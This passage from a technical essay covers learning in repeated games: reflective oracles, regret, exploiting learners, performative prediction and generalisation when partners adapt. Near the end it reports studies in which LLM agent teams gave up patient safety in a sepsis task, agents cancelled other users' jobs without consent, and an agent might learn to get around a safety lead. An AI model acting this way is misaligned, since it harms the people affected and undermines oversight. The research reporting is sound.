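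Randomising would solve the problem, but a perfectly rational player randomises only when both options are worth exactly the same to her. Foster and Young show how fragile this indifference is when players don't know each other's payoffs. Suppose a match on heads is worth 1 + x to Alice and a match on tails is worth 1, where x is a small number that only she knows. She is indifferent only if she thinks Bob will play heads with probability 1/(2 + x), which is 10/21 when x is 0.1. Her forecast depends on her initial beliefs and the moves so far, but not on x, because x contains no information about Bob. After ten rounds there are 4¹⁰ possible histories, or about a million, and each leaves her indifferent for at most one value of x. If x is drawn at random from a continuous range, the probability that it is one of those values is zero.

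Players who care only about the present round will therefore almost surely choose a definite side every time. If both predicted well, each would anticipate the other's move, and one of them would be knowingly choosing the losing side. At least one must therefore be predicting badly.

Foster and Young prove that patience doesn't help. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, either player can expect about zero by tossing a fair coin. Their payoffs nearly cancel, so two accurate forecasters can each expect only about zero. If one were almost certain to play a particular side, the other could exploit this and expect more. Accurate forecasts would therefore require both to randomise for many rounds in a row, which again requires an exact indifference that has probability zero. When the payoffs are changed slightly at random before play starts, it is almost certain that at least one player never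 learns to predict the other and that play never comes close to equilibrium. The result holds for every learning rule based on observed moves, Bayesian or not.

The theorem also depends heavily on perfect rationality. It doesn't cover players who randomise when two options are *nearly* equal, even though they lose very little by doing so. The softmax learners that found the right mix in Death in Damascus behave this way.

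### An oracle that can answer questions about itself

Leike and colleagues found a large class with a grain of truth by giving all the players access to a *reflective oracle*. In computer science, an oracle is an imaginary device that programs can consult. This one answers whether a given program outputs 1 with probability above p, even if that program consults the same oracle. It must answer yes if the probability is higher than p and no if it is lower. If the probability is exactly p, it may answer at random.

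This freedom removes the usual paradox. For example, a program might query the oracle on whether the program is more likely to play heads than tails, then play tails if the answer is yes and heads if it is no. The only consistent oracle returns yes half the time, which makes the program play heads half the time.

The class consists of every policy that a program with access to the oracle can compute. To choose between two actions, a player can construct a program that outputs 1 with probability

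½ · (1 + value of the first action − value of the second)

and ask the oracle whether this is above 1/2. The player takes the first action if the answer is yes. When the actions are equally good, the oracle's random answer makes the choice, so the best response is still a policy in the class. A player who would otherwise never randomise can then end up doing so in the proportions that equilibrium requires.

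Leike and colleagues were mainly interested in players who don't know the game either. A Bayesian may then fail even with a grain of truth, because fear of a trap can stop it from exploring. Players who use Thompson sampling explore more, and the probability that each of them is playing within ε of a best response approaches 1. But this standard only measures play from the current position onwards, so a player who has already fallen into a trap can satisfy it.

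According to Wyeth and colleagues, who include Leike and Taylor, the 2016 paper suggested that the oracle would also meet Kalai and Lehrer's conditions but did not prove it. The 2025 paper explicitly constructs the class of policies and proves the claim for known repeated games. In matching pennies, players who care little about the future eventually choose heads and tails about equally often.

The construction avoids Nachbar's conflict by violating the third condition. One policy in the class goes through a list of all the programs and, in round t, does the opposite of what the oracle indicates program t would do. Every deterministic program on the list therefore makes at least one move that this policy would never make in that round.

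Wyeth and colleagues avoid Foster and Young's theorem in a less satisfying way. They observe that their setting doesn't allow random perturbations of payoffs by arbitrary real numbers. A program can compute only countably many payoffs, so a draw from a continuous range has zero probability of landing on any of them. The two theorems therefore apply to different games, and neither weakens the other.

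A more practical worry is that all the players have to consult the same oracle. Wyeth and colleagues call this assumption critical and find it hard to justify, although they speculate that it might suit members of a common culture. Some reflective oracles can at least be approximated. A program can keep improving its answers until they are as close to the oracle's as anyone likes, but it can't compute how close they are at any given time.

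### Learners that predict themselves

Meulemans and colleagues change each agent's hypotheses to describe a whole universe that includes the agent itself. The agent therefore predicts its own actions along with everything else. Its choice can then be evidence about what similar agents will choose.

In the prisoner's dilemma, let c be the probability that the other player makes the same choice as the agent, whichever choice that is. With the payoffs used earlier, cooperating is worth 3c and defecting is worth c + 5(1 − c), so cooperating is better if c is above 5/7. An agent that treats the other player's move as independent of its own always defects in a single round.

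If their prior contains a grain of truth, these self-predicting agents converge to what Meulemans and colleagues call a *subjective embedded equilibrium*, in which each agent's policy is a best response to its beliefs about the universe, including how its own actions correlate with those of others. The prior favours simple universes, and a universe with similar agents takes less information to describe, so the agents expect some similarity from the start. To supply the grain of truth, Meulemans and colleagues construct a predictor that can reason about universes containing agents that use the same predictor. This predictor is an alternative to the reflective oracle and is just as idealised.

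This result does not settle the dispute between Kosoy and the decision theorists, because a grain of truth does not determine which rule for choosing is right. Suppose two agents that care only about the present round have cooperated every time, and both correctly expect this to continue. Whether they should go on cooperating depends on what each thinks would happen if it defected, and their record contains no defections. Kalai and Lehrer's learners and those of Meulemans and colleagues can both learn to predict perfectly, but they use different rules for choosing and can converge to different outcomes.

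### What low regret achieves

Players who never learn to predict each other can still show regular behaviour on average. Foster and Young mention that in matching pennies, players who respond to each other's past frequencies, as in the table above, show each side half the time in the long run. Low regret produces a more general regularity of this kind without assumptions about priors.

Alice and Bob play T rounds, and we then draw one of those rounds at random. Alice's external regret divided by T is what she would gain on average by switching to her best fixed action while Bob's moves stayed the same. If this shrinks to zero for both players, the distribution of the drawn pair of moves approaches a *coarse correlated equilibrium*, a distribution from which neither player would gain by switching to a fixed action in advance.

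*Swap regret*, a stricter measure, is a player's shortfall from the best rule for replacing their actions, such as "whenever I played left, play right instead". If every player's swap regret per round shrinks to zero, the frequencies of their joint moves approach a *correlated equilibrium*, in which no player would gain by changing their move after learning the one the distribution assigns them.

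The difference can be large. Suppose two friends each get 3 if they meet, either at a café or in a park. They can reach the park by a free path or by a road with a toll of 1. On even days both go to the café, and on odd days both take the toll road to the park, so each averages 2.5. If one friend kept alternating, the other would average 1.5 by always going to the café or always taking the free path, and 0.5 by always taking the toll road. Neither friend therefore has any external regret, although both pay a pointless toll every other day. Their swap regret is 0.5 a day, because replacing the toll road with the free path would have saved 1 on half the days.

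Both kinds of equilibrium are defined for a single round, so they leave out cooperation that depends on reputation. In the prisoner's dilemma, the only equilibrium of either kind is mutual defection, where each player earns 1 per round instead of the 3 they would earn by cooperating. A learner that minimizes policy regret can do better, but the guarantees require restrictions that another learner may not satisfy.

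### Exploiting a learner

A strategist who knows that the other player, the learner, is minimising regret can take advantage of it. In the game below, each cell lists the strategist's reward first and the learner's second.

| | Learner plays Left | Learner plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| Strategist plays Up | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| Strategist plays Down | 1, 0 | 3, 1 |

Up always earns the strategist 1 more than Down, so two players with low external regret end up playing Up and Left, which earns the strategist 2 and the learner 1. Suppose instead the strategist randomises each round and plays Down 51% of the time. The learner finds that Right earns 0.51 on average and Left 0.49, and settles on Right. The strategist now averages 3.49 and the learner 0.51. The learner has no regret, because Right is its best reply to the strategist's mix.

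A strategist who commits to the best possible mix in this way and lets the other player respond gets the *Stackelberg* payoff. Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019) prove in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* that, under mild assumptions, a strategist can always get at least this much from a learner with low external regret. If the learner has only two actions, the strategist can't get more. With three or more actions, the strategist can sometimes get more if the learner is *mean-based*, roughly meaning it favours whichever action has earned the most on average so far.

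A second game shows how:

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Down | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

No fixed mix of Up and Down earns the strategist more than 0 a round. The strategist profits only when it plays Down and the learner plays Right, but a learner facing Down more than half the time would prefer Middle. Now suppose the strategist plays Up for 500 rounds and then Down for 500, and the learner always picks the action with the highest total payoff so far.

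| Rounds | Strategist | Learner | Strategist's total | Learner's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–500 | Up | Left | 0 | 50 |
| 501–550 | Down | Left | 0 | −50 |
| 551–1,000 | Down | Right | 900 | 0 |

Middle would earn the learner 1 in each of the last 450 rounds, but the learner avoids it because Middle did badly in the first half. The learner earns nothing overall, and no fixed action would have earned more, so its external regret is zero, while its swap regret is 450. This fits another result from Deng and colleagues, that a strategist can get no more than the Stackelberg payoff from a learner with low swap regret. Such a learner can still get 0.51 instead of 1 in the earlier game.

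Later work has looked at the limits of exploiting a learner. *Computational Intractability of Strategizing against Online Learners* (2025) concerns how hard it is to compute a good strategy against one. That difficulty protects learners from an optimal opponent in complicated games, but a two-phase plan like the one above takes hardly any computation. In a matching-pennies example in *Noise Shapes the Surplus* (2026), the strategist's surplus can't grow faster than √T. At that rate, a million rounds would yield a surplus of around 1,000, or 0.001 a round.

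### The maximin payoff and the folk theorem

In the 2019 thread under Finnveden's essay, Kosoy thought that partial hypotheses might solve the grain-of-truth problem, at least well enough for learners to reach an ordinary Nash equilibrium. Kosoy has since concluded that infra-Bayesian learners more or less do this in repeated two-player games, but in a disappointing way.

Such a learner can use the hypothesis that the game has particular payoffs and the other player might do anything. This hypothesis is true of any opponent, so there is no circularity. The learner then secures its maximin payoff, the most it can guarantee itself whatever the other player does. In the prisoner's dilemma this payoff is 1 a round, which the learner gets by defecting.

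The *folk theorem* explains why this counts as reaching a Nash payoff. If the players of a repeated game are patient enough, every achievable combination of average payoffs that gives each player more than their maximin payoff is the result of some Nash equilibrium. Suppose Alice always cooperates while Bob defects in 60% of rounds on a schedule they both know. Alice averages 1.2 and Bob 4.2. If each threatens to defect forever once the other departs from the schedule, neither gains by departing, because each would then get only 1 per round. Constant mutual cooperation, at 3 each, and permanent mutual defection, at 1 each, are also equilibrium outcomes.

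Securing the maximin payoff therefore rules out almost none of the possible equilibria. As Kosoy admits, the learner doesn't need to understand the other player's mind, only the rules of the game. Kalai and Lehrer's theorem is more demanding about how the players behave, but it doesn't select among these equilibria either.

Kosoy also points out that tit-for-tat is a less complete answer to the prisoner's dilemma than people tend to think. Mutual defection remains an equilibrium no matter how patient the players are. If they know which round is the last, mutual defection is the only equilibrium, although tit-for-tat comes very close to being an equilibrium in a long game.

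### Should good learners reach efficient outcomes?

An outcome is *Pareto efficient* if no player could do better without another doing worse. Demski saw no reason not to require good learners to reach efficient outcomes when they meet others that use the same algorithm. Kosoy initially disagreed and thought it more reasonable to expect a Nash equilibrium or some refinement of it.

Demski had in mind a method resembling *Pavlov*, a strategy that repeats its last move after a good payoff and switches after a bad one. Suppose two Pavlov players are cooperating and one defects by mistake. The defector gets 5 and keeps defecting, while the other gets 0 and switches to defecting. Both then get 1 and switch back to cooperating. Two tit-for-tat players would instead take turns defecting after such a mistake.

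The simple version of Pavlov is easy to exploit. Against a player who always defects, it alternates between cooperating for 0 and defecting for 1, so it averages half its maximin payoff. Demski's version eventually learns the best response to an environment that isn't an agent, but Demski conceded that it converges slowly and is not especially hard to exploit. It also requires deterministic payoffs.

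Kosoy accepted that the idea was worth studying but asked what would count as the same algorithm, and whether cooperating with it would make the agent do much worse elsewhere. Another difficulty is that efficiency doesn't determine who gets what. The schedule that gives Alice 1.2 and Bob 4.2 is efficient, and so is the one that gives Alice 4.2 and Bob 1.2. If each player insists on the schedule that favours them and punishes anything else, they may end up with 1 each.

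Later in the thread, Kosoy moved towards Demski's position. Kosoy had earlier suggested that efficient outcomes might be overwhelmingly likely because learners could reach them from the widest range of starting points. A calculation with just two strategies makes this plausible. Over 100 rounds, tit-for-tat earns 300 against itself and 99 against constant defection. Constant defection earns 104 against tit-for-tat and 100 against itself. A player should pick tit-for-tat if the chance that the opponent uses it is above 1/197, or about half a percent. The range might be very different with more strategies.

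Kosoy's new argument selected among outcomes using *thermodynamic equilibrium*, a concept from Kosoy's earlier work on "metathreats". Kosoy was fairly confident of a theorem for the repeated prisoner's dilemma in which each player's move can depend only on the other's previous move: as γ approaches 1, mutual cooperation should be the only thermodynamic equilibrium.

Kosoy conjectured that this extends to a wide range of repeated games and to strategies with a finite number of internal states, so that every thermodynamic equilibrium is Pareto efficient as γ approaches 1. The conjecture may have to exclude strategies that change permanently, such as the grim opponent's. The games must also let players return to earlier situations, since otherwise a one-shot prisoner's dilemma would qualify. If the conjecture is true, there is good reason to hope that suitable learners also reach efficient outcomes,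 although it covers only the equilibria and not how players learn them.

Kosoy has more recently claimed that, in a certain limit, infra-Bayesian learners converge to Pareto efficient outcomes, given reasonable priors and some assumptions about the learning algorithm that Kosoy doesn't yet fully understand. Kosoy calls this *infra-Bayesian haggling*, but has not written out the full proof, and expects the case where hypotheses involve chance to be much harder than the deterministic one. The agents still don't seem to learn how the other player thinks. Kosoy describes them as using something like trial and error until they find an arrangement that lasts.

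## What a generalisation guarantee covers when others react

An arrangement that two learners reached by trial and error may break down when one of them meets someone new. Learning theory offers guarantees, called generalisation bounds, that a trained agent will do as well with others as it did in training, but they assume that the agent's arrival doesn't change the people or programs it meets.

### The step that fails

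Nowak's bound for choosing among N candidate rules is typical. The argument from n examples to a promise about the future has four steps:

1. For any one rule, the average reward over n independent examples from a distribution D is probably close to the rule's expected reward under D.
2. With probability at least 1 − q, this holds for all N rules at once, to within √((ln N + ln(2/q)) / 2n).
3. The rule with the highest average therefore has an expected reward under D within twice that distance of the best rule's.
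4. The rule will earn its expected reward under D when people use it.

Steps 1 to 3 are mathematics and stay true whatever happens later. Step 4 is a claim about the world, and it holds only if the distribution the rule is applied to does not depend on which rule the designer picked. If deploying the rule changes D, the bound still describes the old distribution. More examples don't help, because they only reduce the error in steps 2 and 3.

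*Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar et al., 2026) gives the example of a company that tests a new route planner on selected drivers in San Francisco before releasing it to the whole Bay Area. A quiet side street that can absorb a few hundred test drivers would fill up if a hundred thousand people took it. The company can count how many test drivers change their route because of the predictions, and use that share to estimate how strongly the wider population will respond. The resulting generalisation bounds are weaker for models that change people's behaviour more. In the worst case, the test drivers mislead the company by behaving as predicted while the wider population does the opposite.

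A designer who knows the form of the reaction can do better. The standard theory behind bounds like Nowak's is probably approximately correct (PAC) learning. *PAC Learnability in the Presence of Performativity* (2025) shows how to estimate a classifier's performance after certain kinds of reaction, using only data collected before the reaction. Every class of rules that is learnable in the ordinary sense remains learnable under those kinds of reaction.

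### Three claims about other agents

Suppose a designer trains an agent to play 100-round prisoner's dilemmas, and every partner in training plays tit-for-tat. The agent learns to cooperate in every round and earns 300 points a game. The designer might then make any of three claims:

- Same population: the agent will do as well with new partners drawn from the population it trained with.
- New kinds: the agent will do as well with partners whose strategies were absent from training.
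- Adaptation: the agent will do as well after partners have adjusted to the way it plays.

The same-population claim is true here, since any other tit-for-tat player will also give the agent 300. The new-kinds claim is false, because the agent gets nothing from a constant defector. The adaptation claim is false even if everyone plays tit-for-tat today. Partners who discover that the agent always cooperates can defect in every round, which earns them 500 and leaves the agent with nothing.

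The same-population claim can still hold even though tit-for-tat reacts to the agent's moves, because the designer can treat a whole game with one partner as a single example. If each partner's strategy is drawn at random from a fixed pool before the game, all four steps apply to the reward per game. The designer has to test each candidate policy in its own games, because records of another policy's games don't show how tit-for-tat would have responded to the candidate's moves.

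Adding constant defectors to the training pool would prepare the agent for them, since they defect whichever policy the designer deploys. Preparing for adaptation is harder because the pool of partners depends on the policy. After the designer retrains the agent to handle one response, partners may respond differently to the new agent.

### Forecasts that change what they forecast

In *Performative Prediction* (2020), Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues began the systematic study of this problem in machine learning. A prediction is *performative* if it influences the outcome it predicts. For example, a bank that expects a borrower to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Perdomo and colleagues write D(θ) for the distribution of data that results from deploying a model with parameters θ, and call D the *distribution map*.

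The following numbers fit one of their examples. A bank lends to a risky group and a safe group. It forecasts that a share 1/2 + θ of the risky group and 1/2 − θ of the safe group will default. Because the forecasts affect interest rates, the shares that actually default are 0.7 + 0.2θ and 0.3 − 0.2θ. The loss is the squared error of each forecast, and the reward is 1 minus the loss.

The bank starts with θ = 0, sees 70% of the risky group default, and retrains to θ = 0.2. This raises the group's default rate to 74%, so the bank retrains again. Each retraining replaces θ with 0.2 + 0.2θ.

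| Model | Forecast for the risky group | Share that defaults | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model, θ = 0 | 50% | 70% | 0.7500 |
| First retraining, θ = 0.2 | 70% | 74% | 0.8060 |
| Second retraining, θ = 0.24 | 74% | 74.8% | 0.8114 |
| Stable model, θ = 0.25 | 75% | 75% | 0.8125 |
| Optimal model, θ = 1/3 | 83.3% | 76.7% | 0.8167 |

A model is *performatively stable* if it is the best model for the data that its own deployment produces, so retraining on that data returns the same model. It is *performatively optimal* if no other model would perform better after people reacted to that model instead. Stability, like ratifiability, holds the reaction fixed while varying the model.

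The optimal model in this example makes exaggerated predictions. It raises defaults in the risky group and lowers them in the safe group, which makes outcomes easier to forecast because they are closer to certain. The model is optimal only for the reward that the designer wrote down, and a bank that cares about its borrowers might well prefer the stable model.

Rodemann and colleagues' main measure of error compares a deployed model with the best model for the population after it has reacted to the deployed one. The stable model has no error by this measure, although θ = 1/3 would earn more. Like external regret, the measure leaves out how people would have reacted to the alternative.

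### When retraining converges

The bank's retraining converges because defaults respond only weakly to its forecasts. Perdomo and colleagues call a distribution map *ε-sensitive* if changing the parameters by a distance d moves the distribution by at most εd. They measure this movement as the least work needed to turn the old distribution into the new one, where work is the amount of probability moved times the distance it travels.

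The loss has a curvature of at least γ, which measures how sharply it rises away from its minimum, and β limits how fast its slope changes when the model or the data change. If the bank retrained from two different starting models, the distance between the new models would be at most εβ/γ times the distance between the old ones. When ε is below γ/β, this factor is below 1, so retraining converges to a single stable model from any start. With a factor of 0.5, ten retrainings reduce the distance to about a thousandth, while a factor of 0.99 requires nearly 700.

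Sensitivity also provides a way to repair step 4. Let θ₀ be the model in use when the bank collected its data, and let L be the most that the reward for θ can change when a data point moves by one unit. From the definition of distance between distributions,

reward after deploying θ ≥ expected reward of θ on the old data − L · ε · |θ − θ₀|

For the bank's first retraining, the expected reward on the old data is 0.79. L is 0.4, the change in reward when a borrower defaults instead of repaying, and ε and |θ − θ₀| are both 0.2. The allowance for the reaction is therefore 0.016, and the bank can promise at least 0.774. It actually earns 0.806 because the reaction makes the forecasts come true. If the bank had offered risky borrowers advice instead of charging them more, and this had reduced defaults by the same amount, it would have earned exactly 0.774.

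Without the condition on ε, retraining may never settle. Farina and Perdomo (2026) point out in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* that schools often give extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating is below a cutoff, so the outcome changes abruptly at the cutoff. In an extreme version, a student graduates if the forecast is 1/2 or lower and fails otherwise. A forecast of 0 leads to graduation, so a school that retrains on the latest outcome switches to a forecast of 1. The student then gets no help and fails, so the school switches back to 0. The school is wrong every time and earns a reward of 0, and no single forecast is stable. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that even when reactions are smoother, finding a stable model just beyond the convergence threshold can be as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium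 in a general game.

The school does much better if it averages all past outcomes. Starting from 0, its forecasts are 0, 1, 1/2, 2/3, 1/2, 3/5 and so on, and its reward approaches 0.75, the most that any fixed forecast could earn. Farina and Perdomo prove part of this result more generally. Any algorithm with low external regret produces a series of models over T rounds. Deploying one of these models at random each time gives a mixture that is stable to within the algorithm's regret divided by T, however people react.

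The theorem assumes nothing about the distribution map, but its guarantee is correspondingly weak. For example, when a predictor knows the policy, always taking both boxes is perfectly stable, although taking only one earns far more. The school's forecasts happen to be close to optimal as well as stable, but Farina and Perdomo note that stable forecasts are not always close to optimal.

Randomising among models doesn't guarantee as much in reinforcement learning, where a policy can change both the rewards and which states follow each action. *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, 2026) distinguishes two standards. A mixture is *globally* stable if no other policy would do better in the environments the mixture produces. It is *locally* stable if no small change of policy would seem to help, judging only from the states the deployed policies visit. Suppose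 an agent must open two doors in turn to reach a reward, and its policy is to open neither. The policy is locally stable because opening the first door gains nothing while the second stays shut, but it isn't globally stable because opening both would be better.

Mandal proves that a learner can always reach local stability, but that in some problems every mixture falls short of global stability by at least a fixed amount. If the transitions between states vary only slightly with the policy, the learner can get close to global stability, but a gap proportional to that variation can remain, and a learner that sees only its own experience cannot always remove it. Even a globally stable policy may be well below the optimum that Chen and Huang aim for.

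### Partners that defeat every learner

Loftin and Oliehoek (2022) show in *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies* that an agent that keeps learning about whoever it meets, instead of relying on a guarantee from training, can't learn to cooperate with every partner, even if the partners always forgive mistakes.

In their game, Alice and Bob each press one of N buttons in every round, and Alice gets 1 if they press the same one. She knows the payoffs but not Bob's strategy. Bob is forgiving in the sense that if Alice commits to a button, her long-run average will not depend on what she did before, so there are no traps. The standard is policy regret per round. For any learning method Alice might use, Loftin and Oliehoek construct a forgiving Bob who makes her regret at least about

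½ · ((N − 2)/N)²

With ten buttons this is 0.32 a round, and it approaches 1/2 as the number of buttons grows.

The proof depends on whether Alice ever settles on one button. If she keeps switching, Bob works out from her method how long she is likely to stay on her current button. He presses buttons at random for that long, and would match her every time afterwards if she stayed. She nearly always switches too soon, so with ten buttons she averages about 0.1 a round, although sticking to any one button would have earned her 1. If Alice does eventually settle, Bob plays at random until she has almost certainly done so, then matches her only on the button she was least likely to choose. A method that might do either is harder to exploit, which explains the lower figure of 0.32.

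This Bob is contrived, but ordinary learners cause some of the same difficulty. If Alice has pressed the left button 1,000 times, a Bob who responds to her past frequencies, as the players in matching pennies did, won't follow her to the right until she has pressed the right button more than 1,000 times. So trials of any fixed length will eventually be too short, as they were with the slow-reacting buttons in Ryabko and Hutter's example.

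The theorem rules out a single method that works with all forgiving partners. It doesn't show that a typical partner is unmanageable, because the proof tailors each Bob to Alice's method. If that method might either settle or keep exploring, Bob's strategy may be impossible to compute. Loftin and Oliehoek leave open whether some computable method works with every computable forgiving partner.

Loftin and Oliehoek also describe assumptions that avoid the result. One is that Bob is *flexible*, meaning that Alice can judge any course of action within a limited time, whatever happened earlier. De Farias and Megiddo's method of following each strategy for many rounds then works. Another is that Bob adapts rationally. He might use a complicated strategy only if he expects it to earn more than a simple one, or he might reason about Alice's reasoning only to a limited depth. They propose these as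 conditions for future guarantees and do not supply a learning method.

Another approach is to specify which partners the guarantee covers. Loftin, Bandyopadhyay and Çelikok (2024), in *On the Complexity of Learning to Cooperate*, consider a population whose members all have low external regret and do well with one another. An outsider who knows nothing else about them still can't be sure of doing well with them, because members may begin each game with an agreed series of moves and treat anyone who gets it wrong as an impostor.

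An outsider that has watched members play each other can do better by imitating a member long enough to reach a good arrangement, then committing to its own part in it. A partner with low regret will keep to the arrangement unless it finds something better for itself. This takes far fewer recorded games than learning to imitate a member throughout, where the number needed can grow exponentially with the length of the game.

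The standard for doing well is modest, however. Loftin and colleagues compare a population's members with the efficient Nash equilibria of a single round, so a population that always defects in the prisoner's dilemma meets this standard.

### What tests of trained agents cover

Researchers who train agents for cooperation have long known that an agent can do well with its training partners and badly with others. According to Loftin and Oliehoek, some have trained agents with a wide range of artificial partners, and others with models of real people. Researchers usually test the trained agent with partners held out of training. If these partners come from the same process as the training partners, a good result supports the same-population claim. If they are people, or programs built by another method, a good result supports the new-kinds claim for the kinds tested. Neither test supports the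 adaptation claim unless the partners have had time to learn how the agent behaves.

Two recent studies look at large language models working in groups. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model and sharing a goal. In one task, they were asked to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, catches at least 95% of cases and keeps the average cost to $1,000 per patient. Treatment costs $4,000 and discharge $500, so catching 27 of the 28 cases among the 100 test patients would cost at least $1,445 per patient. The budget allows only 14 treatments, enough to catch half the cases, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost.

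Across about 30 runs for each model and set-up, teams usually gave up more safety than single agents. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the team's program caught 59 percentage points less of the cases than the single agent's did. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 1 point for Sonnet 4.6. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five, at 3 points. How a model behaved on its own therefore didn't predict how it behaved in a team, and neither did its gap on another task.

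Much of the sepsis gap seems to come from agents leaving safety to other agents. Averaged over the models, single agents scored 0.241 higher than teams on a scale from 0 to 1. The difference fell to 0.039 once Srinivasan and colleagues accounted for whether any agent tested the whole program, noticed the harm and tried to fix it. This evidence is only suggestive, because another language model labelled these behaviours after being told how each run had turned out. It did have to support its labels with quotations. In the news task, the same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model. Giving one agent authority over safety, together with a written safety specification, was the most reliable remedy, while group chats and mutual review were unreliable.

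In the other study, *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) built 77 scenarios in which people's requests compete for something shared. They compared a team of agents, each serving a different person, with one coordinator serving everyone. The table gives results for Claude Opus 5 when the team's agents could communicate.

| Shared resource | Measure of success | Coordinator | Team |
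|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | Value of finished jobs, as a share of the best possible | 64% | 30% |
| Software release queue | Value of merged changes, as a share of the best plan | 92% | 81% |
| Clinic calendar | Urgent patient seen in time and displaced patient rebooked | 84.3% | 70.5% |

In a fourth setting, group orders and bookings, coordinators honoured one user's special request about twice as often as teams did. The request nearly always reached the agent that placed the order, but often after that agent had checked its messages for the last time. When Paliskara and colleagues reran failed Opus 5 episodes and blocked checkout until the agent had read everything, 73.1% succeeded, compared with 45.5% in plain reruns. But in the clinic, Opus 5 teams did better when the agents couldn't message each other and relied on shared notes.

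Both studies bear mainly on the new-kinds claim, because they take a model that behaves well alone and put it among other agents. Paliskara and colleagues' margins of error support only a narrow same-population claim, because they cover new runs of the same scenarios, not new scenarios.

Neither study tests the adaptation claim, because no agent gets to study a deployed agent over many runs and change its own strategy in response. Agents do respond to each other within a run. For example, GPT and Qwen agents cancelled or cut back other users' jobs without consent several times per run. The remedies are also untested against agents that adapt across runs. An agent that learned how a safety lead makes decisions might find ways around it, and people who bring their own agents to a shared calendar may not accept a lead at all.

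### Stating a claim that can be defended

A claim that an agent will do well with others needs four details, each of which can make the difference between success and failure:

- *The partner population.* An agent that knows one group's handshake may fail with another group that is just as cooperative.
- *How partners may react.* A promise about the bank's reward needs a limit on how far defaults can move, and Nguyen-Tang and Arora need opponents that respond consistently to similar policies.
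- *How much partners remember.* A partner with unlimited memory can punish a first move forever, or require longer and longer trials.
- *What partners can see of the policy.* A predictor that sees only past actions and one that reads the agent's program can reward opposite choices.

Suppose a company tests its appointment-booking agent with 1,000 booking programs drawn at random from those in use at a country's clinics, and the agent succeeds with 840 of them. Because the company tests a single finished policy, the margin of error need not allow for a choice among candidates, and at 95% confidence it is √(ln 20 / 2,000), or about 0.04. The company can then claim with 95% confidence that the agent will succeed with at least 80% of the booking programs now in use at these clinics, provided that the programs respond by fixed rules, keep no record of earlier conversations and cannot read the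 agent's instructions.

The company needs to test again when any of these conditions stops holding. If clinics install new booking programs, the population has changed. If the programs start sharing records, the agent acquires a reputation, and a thousand separate first meetings no longer show how the programs will treat it. If the agent's instructions become public, the company has to repeat the test after the programs' makers have had time to read them, because a test on the day of publication would still measure how the programs respond to an agent whose instructions their makers haven't read.
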